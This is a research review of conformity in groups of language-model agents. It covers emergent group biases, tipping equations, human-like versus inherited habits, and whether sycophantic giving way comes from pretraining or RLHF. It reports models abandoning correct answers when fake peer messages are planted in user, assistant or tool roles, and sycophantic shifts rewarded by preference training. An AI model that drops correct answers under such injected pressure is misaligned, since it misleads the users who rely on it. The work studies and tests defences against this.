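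Interaction changed individual leanings in three ways. It amplified some, so that a word agents slightly preferred became the usual group choice. It created others. Individual agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of 24 favoured "African". It also reversed some, as when individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Which word a group chose could depend on the model even when individual leanings were almost identical. Given "her" and "his", populations of Phi and QwQ settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

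A simple calculation shows why amplification grows with size. Suppose each agent has a 55% chance of choosing word A on its first move, independently of the others. The chance that A gets more first choices than B is then:

| Number of agents | Chance that A leads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Suppose each agent has a 55% chance of choosing word A over word B before any agent has influenced another. Luck can easily put B ahead in a small group, but it mostly averages out in a large one, so A will probably lead. Because agents are rewarded for matching, they then have a reason to choose the word they have seen most often, and an early lead can grow into unanimity. A large group is therefore nearly certain to settle on A.

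A bare majority count can only strengthen the leaning that agents start with, so creation and reversal also depend on how the model responds to its memories. For example, an agent might slightly favour A on its first move, when its memory is empty, but slightly favour B on most later moves, after a mixture of successes and failures. Asking the model for its preference once measures only its leaning on the first move.

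The same averaging applies to these later choices. In GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and essentially 100% with a thousand. Large Llama populations sometimes failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

The agents choose a label to earn points and give no reasons for it, so it would be a stretch to read these results as the group's opinion about the people the words describe. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents briefly justified their choices. Groups still created biases that grew with group size, but further testing is needed to show whether they also reverse preferences in that version.

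### When a group tips

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied when a slight leaning takes over a debate under the parallel protocol. Her equation adds a leaning to the majority-following curve that De Marzo and colleagues used. Leaving out random fluctuations, the relative gap between the two camps, *m*, changes from one round to the next as

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda z\, m_t + h}{T}\right)$$

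Here λ is how strongly an agent conforms to each peer, *z* is how many peers' answers it reads, and *h* is its own leaning. *T* is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its output. A group tips when λ*z*/*T*, the total pull of the peers relative to the noise, exceeds about 1.

Take agents that would choose the favoured option 52.5% of the time on their own, which corresponds to *h*/*T* = 0.05. The equation gives these shares for the favoured option:

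| Pull of the peers, λ*z*/*T* | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 54.4% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| 1.5 | 52.5% | 61.6% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

Both rows have the same leaning, which barely grows when the pull is weak but comes to dominate the group when the pull is strong. A group with a strong pull and no leaning would also tip to one side, but either side would be equally likely. In a small group, a few unusual answers in the first round can outweigh a slight leaning and send the whole group the other way. The threshold is also less sharp in a small group than in a large one.

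Okawa tested 11 models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1, on choices with no correct answer. Agents chose between the symbols O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should get a set of tasks. She could also adjust the agents' leaning toward one answer by raising its probability. At low temperatures, even weak leanings made groups nearly unanimous, while at high temperatures the groups stayed divided.

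Groups showed a similar pattern in more realistic tasks. GPT-4.1 Nano agents that built stock portfolios together concentrated on American shares, and GPT-3.5 agents that judged pairs of answers favoured the ones GPT-3.5 had written. At a temperature of 0.1, the groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds.

Low temperature can produce agreement without any influence, however. An agent that chooses an option 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 has odds of 3 to 2. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power:

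$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

The agent now chooses the option about 98% of the time, so identical agents in a group would nearly all agree before reading one another's answers. The growth of the bias after the first round is better evidence of influence, as is the finding that groups became less biased when each agent read fewer peers' answers.

The equation also fits some models better than others. Okawa estimated conformity from the debates about Jane and John and found that it was positive for Llama and DeepSeek but negative for the GPT models. The tipping condition can't hold if λ is negative, so if a GPT group agrees on that task, a leaning that all its agents share is a more likely reason than conformity.

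The number of peers an agent reads is easier to change than its tendency to conform. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Claude agents connected to only a few neighbours in a ring kept a wide range of opinions, with a final spread of 6.9. When every agent was connected to every other, the spread fell to 0.2. The spread among DeepSeek agents fell much less, from 4.9 to 3.6. Adding peers may have less effect in very large groups, since De Marzo and colleagues found that agents' tendency to follow the majority usually weakened as groups grew.

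Mixing models also makes a group less likely to tip, because models differ in their leanings and in how they respond to a majority. Okawa compared groups of three copies of one model with groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, and varied how strongly she pushed them towards one answer. The final value of *m* ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones.

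## Is resemblance to human groups evidence of inheritance?

Groups of language models often behave like groups of people. They side with majorities, give a principal's opinion slightly more weight than a teacher's, and often end up agreeing with the first speaker. A natural explanation is that they inherited these habits from the human text they learned to write from.

Models may have inherited their group habits from people, but the resemblance is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Its strength depends on how much more likely the resemblance would be if the models had inherited the habit than if they hadn't. A calculator and a schoolchild both give 12 as half of 24 because that is the correct answer, so their agreement isn't evidence that the calculator learned from children. Similarly, models might follow majorities because majorities are often right, or because the setup matches a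 famous experiment and they reproduce its published result. Post-training may also have given them social habits that people don't have.

### Following others can be rational

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that the answer to a question is A rather than B. It then hears from two peers, each right 70% of the time, and both say B. The agent's starting odds in favour of A are 7 to 3. A peer says B with a probability of 0.3 if the answer is A and 0.7 if it is B, so each independent vote for B multiplies the odds by 3/7:

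$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{3}{7}=\frac{3}{7}$$

The agent's confidence in A should fall to 30%, and it should switch to B. But if the two peers share all their errors, the second adds no information, so the agent should multiply only once, which leaves its confidence in A at 50%.

| Peers who say B | Confidence in A, independent peers | Confidence in A, peers that share all errors |
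|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 50% |

An experimenter would count the agent's switch to B as conformity, although the agent switched only to get the right answer and could have done so without ever having seen an example of a person conforming.

Real models fall between the two columns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to only 2.18 independent voters, calculated with the same kind of formula that Batra and colleagues used for debating agents. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The agent in the example would be about 0.1% sure of A after hearing from nine independent peers, but roughly 27% sure if they counted as only 2.18.

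Other tests show shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The problem may not go away as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models.

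Copies of one model are a special case. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a model's repeated estimates of a quantity varied independently around the same wrong average, so a second copy helps to correct a random error but not a consistent one. An agent that treats its copies as independent experts follows them more than the evidence warrants.

On the rational account, agents should follow others most when they are unsure, and adding more peers should soon stop making a difference if those peers share the same errors. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, which showed the words it was likely to use. It then chose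 between words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

| What the others chose instead of the model's favourite word | Increase in the model's choice of that word, ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, somewhat related | 24 points |
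| A word it never wrote, distant in meaning | 0 points |

A single participant produced a 22-point increase towards another word the model often wrote. In every kind of question that showed an increase, going from five participants to ten changed the average increase by less than three points. Both results fit the rational account, and so does the zero in the last row if the models were very sure or gave little weight to the extra participants. That condition is needed because ten independent peers who are each right 70% of the time should overturn odds of more than 4,000 to 1.

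These models conform, but they almost never followed the group in choosing the distant word, which is probably the closest equivalent of the visibly wrong lines that people sometimes agreed to in Asch's famous experiments. The comparison is loose because a sentence can have several acceptable endings, whereas each of Asch's lines had only one correct match.

The same reasoning can explain some effects of status, because credentials are evidence of accuracy. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), conformity stayed high when the majority had credentials, whatever the model's own status.

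Agents can herd without good reasons for doing so. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that agents will herd if each takes in only a narrow part of what it receives. The group then pools a limited number of opinions, however large it grows. From outside, this would look much like a crowd of people following one another.

The rational account explains why conformity is useful, but not how a model acquired it. A model could have learned to follow majorities from human text, or from post-training that rewarded correct answers. Showing that conformity is sensible therefore doesn't rule out inheritance, though it does mean that inheritance isn't needed to explain the behavior.

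### When there is nothing to get right

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people conform. Under informational influence, people follow others because others may know better. Under normative influence, they follow others to be accepted or to avoid conflict. The rational account above covers only informational influence, so it would have more difficulty explaining normative influence in models.

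*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests for such conformity with a question that has no right answer. A model takes part in a meeting of 20 that will vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. Its prompt gives it a private preference for one fruit and states that several colleagues prefer the other. In one version the ballot is secret, and in the other everyone will see the model's name and vote.

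When four colleagues disagreed with them, four of the six models conformed more if the vote was public, even though who sees the vote has no bearing on which fruit is better. GPT-5.1 didn't, but it conformed much more when the prompt said that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of these changes. Five models also conformed more when their colleagues had inspected the room, which is ordinary informational influence.

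The effect of a public ballot looks like a pattern learned from text about people, since a model has no colleagues to please or job to lose. This is some of the better evidence for inheritance, but the experiment is small. Five of the six models ran with a temperature at or near 0, where repeating a prompt 120 times mostly produces the same answer, so the results depend on the wording of a few prompts about fruit. A model might also treat the sentence about public votes as a hint about what the experimenter wants.

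Bito and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of influence changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. The changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the two may work differently inside the model. But the prompts also contained different sentences, which alone would probably make the early layers respond differently.

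### Recognising a famous experiment

Many textbooks describe Asch's experiment and its result. A model could therefore conform in a copy of the experiment because it has learned how subjects are expected to behave.

An August 2026 benchmark tested this by varying two things. The prompt either told the model that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment or presented the same task as routine. The task was either the textbook one about line lengths or an altered version in which the model matched strings of invented symbols. In every version, five scripted peers gave the same wrong answer first. These are the shares of answers that followed them:

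| Model | Lines, no label | Lines, labelled as Asch | Symbols, no label | Symbols, labelled as Asch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

Without the label, hardly any answers followed the majority. With it, gpt-oss-120B conformed more than twice as often as Asch's subjects did on the line task. In its replies, it stated the correct answer and then abandoned it to go along with the group. An experimenter who had run only the labelled version might have reported a strong human-like tendency to conform.

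The altered task helps show what each model had learned. When the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed on 46% of the line questions but only 4% of the symbol questions. This suggests that its conformity depended on the familiar textbook material. Under the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed on 97% of the line questions and 86% of the symbol questions, so it seems to have applied a more general idea of how a conformity experiment goes.

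The label may also have worked as an instruction, since telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment comes close to asking it to conform. Using the wrong label would help separate the two explanations. If the model conformed only when the prompt named a conformity experiment, it would be following the label.

Models also learn about Asch's results from human text, so conformity that comes from knowing those results is inherited in a loose sense. But the model would have inherited a description of the habit rather than the habit itself. This matters in practice because tasks such as planning a budget or checking a proof give agents no cue to reproduce Asch's results.

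The models didn't conform when there was no label, but this doesn't conflict with the large effects that Ko and colleagues found. Matching lines is easy enough for a model to be sure of its answer. Ko's questions were much harder, and the prompts told the models to rely on their peers, so the rational account would predict more conformity in that study.

The same benchmark tested for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the number and 1 means adopting it, people score about 0.5. gpt-oss-120B scored 0 on quantities it knew and between 0.9 and 1 on invented ones. People rely partly on the number even when they know something about the subject, but the model relied on it only when it had no other information. This looks more like sensible use of evidence than a copy of the human bias.

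### Habits that people don't have

If models simply reproduced human social behaviour, their conversations should resemble human ones in tone and variety. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) compared chats between people with chats among agents running on eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The researchers call the simulated societies utopian because they were unusually polite and free of conflict.

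The models also invented unusual populations. When Bian and colleagues had them make up social roles for the agents, the roles included far too many professionals and very few farm workers or labourers:

| Occupation | Share of world employment | Share of roles the models made up | Share of job mentions in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Farming, fishing and elementary work | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

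The last column comes from Google Books, which stands in for training text. The models' roles resemble those in books much more than those in the world. A model can therefore differ sharply from people because it learned from human writing, which describes some lives far more often than others.

The agents' positive tone may come from post-training. Bian and colleagues examined two collections of rated answers that developers use for post-training and found that the preferred answers were more positive than the rejected ones. They didn't train a model on either collection to see whether it became more positive, so this is only a correlation. A tone learned this way would still count as inherited if the raters were human.

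Early topics also persisted longer in the agents' chats than in the human ones. People show this primacy effect too, so the models exaggerated a human tendency. The instruction to write messages that fit the ongoing conversation may have contributed. The effect was weaker in the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which also had a less positive tone than the others.

The human chats are an imperfect baseline. Researchers collected them by giving pairs of crowdworkers topics or personas to talk about. The workers weren't trying to decide anything as a group, and as paid strangers they may have had little reason to stay on a topic.

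Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) provide a closer comparison of tone in *AI-human hybrid conversations*. They had GPT-5.2 agents comment on 120 Reddit posts, with and without personas based on real users. They also collected threads from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write all the posts. Sentiment is scored from −1 to 1, and similarity measures how close the comments in a thread are in meaning.

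| Who wrote the comments | Sentiment | Toxicity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.14 | 0.108 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5.2 without personas | 0.29 | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.2 with personas | 0.22 | 0.035 | 0.458 |
| Agents on Moltbook | 0.34 | 0.013 | 0.321 |

The positive tone appears in both settings, so it isn't peculiar to GPT-5.2. The similarity among comments is harder to interpret because one model wrote all the simulated comments in a thread, while many people wrote the Reddit ones, so some of the similarity is due to the design. Moltbook's agents run on different models, and similarity in its threads is closer to the human level, but those threads also cover different subjects.

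Chakraborty and colleagues then had 221 students discuss Thanksgiving online, either with only other people or with AI agents taking part. In the human-only threads, the students' posts had a similarity of 0.40, much higher than on Reddit and not far below that of the agents with personas. People evidently also write alike when they all discuss the same holiday. A claim that models are more uniform than people therefore needs a human comparison on the same topic.

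The students' posts were more varied when agents took part, with a similarity of about 0.30. There were only three threads in each condition, so this could be partly luck, but it gives no sign that the agents' sameness spread to the students. The students were also poor at detecting the agents, so whether a conversation seems human is not a good test of what produced it. After the discussion, 61% of those in human-only threads thought that someone in their thread was an AI, about the same as in the threads that did include agents.

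### Too much agreement

Groups of models may also reach agreement where people would remain divided. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts and opposing positions on moral dilemmas and news issues. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3.5 Flash. After three rounds of discussion, their positions were much less diverse than those in real online discussions.

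That comparison is biased, though. Wan and colleagues chose the moral dilemmas because human commenters disagreed about them, which guaranteed a high level of human diversity. The agents also had to update their views after reading the others' responses, which forum commenters don't have to do. Agents prompted to be stubborn stayed much more divided.

The agents may have been returning to an opinion they already shared. The final majority matched the answer the model gave alone in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whom. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so random guesses would have matched about half the time. The model's initial leaning seems to explain some of the agreement but leaves much of it unexplained.

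In the 1980s, Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that human groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows and neglect facts that only one member holds. Wan's agents also lost facts in the same experiment, a resemblance that could easily mislead. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 groups in which every agent read all the others lost 68% of the important facts after three rounds, compared with 19% when the agents revised their views alone.

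The agents had to fit their updated view into one paragraph after reading several others, so they had to leave some facts out. GPT-4.1 lost the most facts, and in a separate test it also wrote the shortest summaries, averaging 87 words against 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini. Wan and colleagues treat this only as suggestive evidence, but a habit of writing briefly could reproduce a well-known failure of human groups without the social causes behind it.

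### What persuades models and people

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared how people and language models reacted to the same arguments. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the poster and the other hadn't. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, played the poster and judged each reply separately.

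The models disagreed with the real posters on 41% to 46% of replies, while guessing would have produced 50% disagreement. Their Cohen's kappa with the posters, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.08 and 0.18. The models agreed considerably more with one another.

These scores don't show that models are persuaded differently from humans, because another person might do no better. Whether a reply changes someone's mind depends on that person's history and mood, and the models had only what the poster had written. The study needed a group of people doing the same task to show how much agreement to expect.

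The differences in what persuaded people and models are more informative. Longer replies and replies with links persuaded both more often. But replies that introduced new vocabulary persuaded people more often and models less often, while replies that stayed close to the original post persuaded models more often. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though there were only about 60 such replies. Replies that combined emotion with claims of credibility persuaded people 43% of the time and models 49%.

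All eight models were harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as observers than when they played the poster. People usually show the opposite pattern, believing that messages influence others more than themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster changes its view because the objection arrives in the user role. Changing its view for that reason would be a form of sycophancy, which a model could have learned in post-training.

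### Which similarities and differences count

A resemblance to human groups is better evidence of inheritance when the behavior has no practical use and appears without a cue from the experimenter. Following a majority is weaker evidence because it is useful on most factual questions. The junior GPT agents' frequent use of "I", which Vijjini and colleagues observed, is stronger evidence because it matches the human pattern but doesn't help with the task and would be hard to produce on purpose. Human text is the obvious source, but we can't tell from the resemblance whether the pattern survived from that text or whether post-training strengthened it.

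When models behave differently from people, that is evidence against faithful imitation, but not necessarily against inheritance. The invented professionals differ from the world's population because they resemble the books, and an overly positive tone may reflect what human raters preferred. A difference counts against inheritance only if the behaviour also differs from the text and ratings that the model learned from.

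People are more willing to continue a failing project if they have already invested in it, and they have written at length about this bias, known as the sunk cost effect. In the August 2026 benchmark, gpt-oss-120B showed practically no such effect, with or without a label, although the prompts made the bias easy to avoid by stating that the project had poor prospects. This plausibly shows that training on text about a human habit doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt it. To find out which habits models did pick up from text, researchers have to examine them before and after post-training.

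## Does the tendency to give way come from pretraining or from later training?

Researchers often blame post-training for models' tendency to give way. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reported sycophancy in five AI assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training that rewards the kinds of answer people preferred. In a dataset of such preferences, agreement with a user's stated views was one of the better predictors of which answer people chose. That study examined how assistants respond to users, but Wynn and colleagues offered the same explanation for agents that abandon correct answers in a debate.

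If RLHF is the cause, base models should keep their answers under pressure much more often than the assistants built from them. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison on the same four pairs of small open models and reached opposite conclusions.

### How preference training could strengthen agreement

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more agreeable. In a standard idealisation of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply *y* by a factor that grows with its reward:

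$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $r(y)$ is the reward for the reply, and β is the strength of the training. Suppose the model endorses a user's false belief with probability *p*. After a little training, *p* changes by approximately

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{other}})$$

The two averages are the average reward for replies that endorse the belief and the average reward for replies that don't. The whole expression is β times the covariance between endorsing the belief and earning reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, this covariance determines the direction of the change.

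For example, if a model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, endorsing replies earn 0.2 more on average, and β is 1, the rate rises by about 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 3.2 percentage points. If those replies earned 0.2 less, the rate would fall by the same amount. A model that never endorsed false beliefs would stay at zero in both cases.

Finding the tendency to give way in a base model therefore wouldn't rule out a contribution from RLHF, which could still strengthen it. The theory doesn't imply that RLHF always does so, because raters who reward correct answers heavily enough will weaken the tendency.

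### Three peers who agree on a wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, showed models multiple-choice questions from the humanities part of MMLU, together with answers from three other models instructed to argue persuasively for the same wrong option. A closing line stated that all three agreed. One question asks what Kant considered good without qualification. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly chose "a good will" when it saw only the question, but switched to "right action" when the other models argued for that.

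The experiment used only questions on which a model gave the correct answer a probability above 80% without peers. The prompt ended with the words "The correct answer is (", so that the next piece of text had to be a letter. These are the shares of questions on which each model gave way, with the base model first and the instruction-tuned model second:

| Family | Named peers, in the user role | Unnamed peers, in the user role | Named peers, in the assistant role |
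|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% / 75.8% | 90.6% / 81.0% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% / 87.2% | 73.5% / 56.8% | 96.3% / 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% / 15.2% | 50.0% / 24.6% | 56.9% / 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% / 8.3% | 7.6% / 10.7% | 92.1% / 43.2% |

The base model gave way more often in 8 of these 12 comparisons. But the two versions of a model didn't pass the 80% filter on the same set of questions, and the base models passed it on only 189 to 315 of the 400. When Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the versions only on questions that both had passed, the base model gave way at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions involved Mistral.

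These percentages are based on a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a prompt, rather than on the letters that the models chose. A model counts as giving way if its activations in a late layer are closer to those it typically has for the wrong answer than to those for the right one. Activations that carried no information about the answer would be closer to the wrong answer's about half the time. The base Gemma figures, which lie between 50% and 57% in all three columns, may therefore reflect confusion as much as influence, but the Llama figures are too high to explain this way.

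The experiment is good evidence that a model can give way to its peers without any post-training. It is weaker evidence that post-training helps, because tuning made little difference to Llama and had mixed effects on Mistral.

### Where the peers' influence enters the network

To find out where in the network the wrong answer takes over, Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. It works as follows:

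1. Run the model on the question about Kant without any peers, and save its activations at every layer. It favours the right answer.
2. Run it again with the three peers. It now favours the wrong answer.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer, replace the activations at the last position in the prompt with those saved from the first run.
4. Measure how much of the right answer's lost probability returns, then try the next layer.

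Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers. Over all 400 questions, the peers lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.76 on average. Patching at layers 10 to 12 restored none of the lost probability, patching at layer 14 restored 0.29, and patching at layer 16 restored 0.67. Patching at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the lost probability.

The early patches fail because later layers can still draw on the peers' messages elsewhere in the prompt and restore the wrong answer. Little more influence arrives after layer 18, so the late patches succeed. Most of the peers' influence must therefore arrive between layers 14 and 18 at the position where the model answers. The tuned Mistral model showed nearly the same pattern.

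The patching results come from tuned models, so they alone can't show that base models give way by the same route. For the base models, Kumarappan and Mujoo used a coarser method, which reads off the answer a model would give if it stopped at each layer. The wrong answer began to dominate at layer 17 or 18 in base Llama and at layer 17 in the tuned version. The layers also matched between the base and tuned versions of Gemma, and nearly matched for Mistral.

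They then patched attention separately from the other main part of each layer, which processes each position by itself. Only patching attention made a difference. Any influence from the peers should produce this result, since attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. A model that just copied a letter from earlier in the prompt would show the same result, so this finding isn't evidence of anything specifically social.

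### Chat roles, warnings and dissent

The peers' influence on a model depended strongly on where the script placed their messages. With four peers, three of them wrong, the tuned Llama gave way on 13% of questions when the messages were in the user role, 60% when they were in the assistant role, and 77% when they were in tool output. When all four peers were wrong, it gave way on 80% in the user role and 98% in the assistant role. Tests with five and six peers produced the same pattern. The model mostly gave way only to a unanimous group when the messages were in the user role, but a clear majority was enough in the other two roles.

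The quality of the argument mattered little when the peers' messages appeared in the assistant role. Even when the three peers were prompted to give almost nonsensical reasons, the tuned Llama gave way on 93% of questions in that role, compared with 30% in the user role. Messages in the assistant role look like the model's own earlier replies, so this difference fits the evidence from Batra and colleagues that models treat text differently when the prompt attributes it to them.

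Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried five warnings in the system role. The best one told the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said, and to verify them with its own reasoning. The weakest, which told it to trust its initial judgment, reduced giving way only from 76% to 57%. They tested the best warning on four kinds of pressure:

| What the prompt contained | No warning | Best warning |
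|---|---|---|
| Three named peers and a line stating that they agree | 75.8% | 10.8% |
| Three unnamed peers and "3 out of 3 sources say the answer is X" | 82.3% | 36.8% |
| Three unnamed peers and "The correct answer is X" | 69.8% | 41.8% |
| "The correct answer is X", with no peers | 64.0% | 50.3% |

The warning worked best on the kind of claim it described. The last row is a harsh test because a bare statement doesn't mention other models, so the warning doesn't apply to it. But the result shows that one instruction doesn't protect a model against every way of presenting a wrong answer.

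The paper also reports that the warning had almost no effect when the prompt didn't end with the start of an answer. That result is hard to trust because, on those prompts, the main measurement placed all 16 conditions between 43% and 49%, however strong the pressure. Its reference points came from a different position in the text. Kumarappan and Mujoo recalibrated it only for the four-peer tests, so it may have failed to detect the warning's effect.

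One correct peer reduced the tendency to give way more than most of the warnings did, and it helped in every role. When one of the three wrong peers argued for the right answer instead, the share of questions on which the tuned Llama gave way fell from 76% to 5% in the user role, from 98% to 25% in the assistant role, and from 98% to 44% in the tool role. A dissenter who gave no reasons produced 80% to 90% of this effect, so most of the effect came from naming the right answer. A truthful partner helped Asch's subjects to a similar degree.

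Part of the improvement may be due to the closing line, because a prompt with a dissenter can't truthfully state that all three peers agree. In a separate test with unnamed peers, adding such a line raised the share from 36% to 81%. Planting a correct dissenter is also difficult in practice, because the developer needs to know the correct answer. But dissent may help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that adding a participant who gave a different wrong answer from the rest made models considerably more likely to keep their original answer if they had been prone to conform.

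### The opposite result

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that the susceptibility comes largely from post-training. They tested the same four pairs of models and added OLMo-2-7B. Each prompt contained one of seven misleading cues instead of a group of peers. The cues included a user's guess, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had chosen a wrong option.

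In this study, a flip occurs when a model's most likely letter is correct without the cue but changes to the suggested wrong letter with it. In four of the five families, the base model had fewer than 5% as many flips as the tuned model. But these are raw counts, and the base models answered far fewer questions correctly without the cue, so they had fewer correct answers that could flip.

The published totals also give the number of times each model kept its correct answer, which makes it possible to work out a rate. The last two columns divide the flips by the flips and kept answers together, leaving out changes to a third option:

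| Family | Flips, base | Flips, tuned | Base flips as a share of tuned flips | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,626 | 1.7% | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7,146 | 3.9% | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 152% | 54% | 24% |

By this count, base Mistral and base OLMo flip at 13% and 12% of the rate of their tuned versions, so the figure of under 5% doesn't hold for them. The difference between base and tuned models is still very large in four families, and the difference in how many answers they got right can't explain it.

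Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs that the cues affected the base models' activations without changing their answers. They took the prompts on which a tuned model had flipped or kept its answer, ran them through its base model, and tested whether the activations could be used to distinguish the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the cues improved the score by 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families with low base flip rates. The improvement was largest for a user's suggested answer, at 0.17, and very small for the other cues.

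### Why the same models behaved so differently

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Kumarappan and Mujoo | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Three peers who argue for one wrong answer | One misleading cue |
| End of the prompt | The start of an answer, "The correct answer is (" | A request to reply with a single letter |
| Questions counted | Right answer above 80% without pressure | Right answer most likely without the cue |
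| Base and tuned compared on | The same questions | Different questions |
| How the answer is read | From activations in a late layer | From the most likely letter |

Stronger pressure could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. Both studies include a test in which the wrong answer seems to come from the assistant's own earlier turns. It is the closest match between them, although one study uses three such turns and the other uses a single committed answer. The flip rates for Gupta and colleagues again come from their published counts:

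| Family | Kumarappan and Mujoo, base | Tuned | Gupta and colleagues, base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 98% | 0.8% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 100% | 3% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 49% | 0.5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 43% | 95% | 28% |

The tuned models gave way readily in both studies. The studies conflict on three of the base models, most likely because those models didn't treat Gupta and colleagues' prompts as questions to answer. The prompts used the tuned models' chat format, with markers that a base model may hardly have seen, and ended with an instruction, which a base model isn't trained to follow. A prompt ending in "The correct answer is (" is much easier for a base model to continue sensibly.

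Some details support this explanation. In the MMLU test with a suggested answer, 971 of the tuned Llama's initially correct answers either flipped or stayed the same, but only 159 of the base model's did. When given the start of an answer, the same base model was confidently right on 203 of the 400 questions that Kumarappan and Mujoo used, all of which the tuned model also got right. In another test, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo base models each kept 81 correct answers and flipped on none. Four different models would get identical results if each gave the same letter for every question, and the lack of flips would then not be evidence of resistance.

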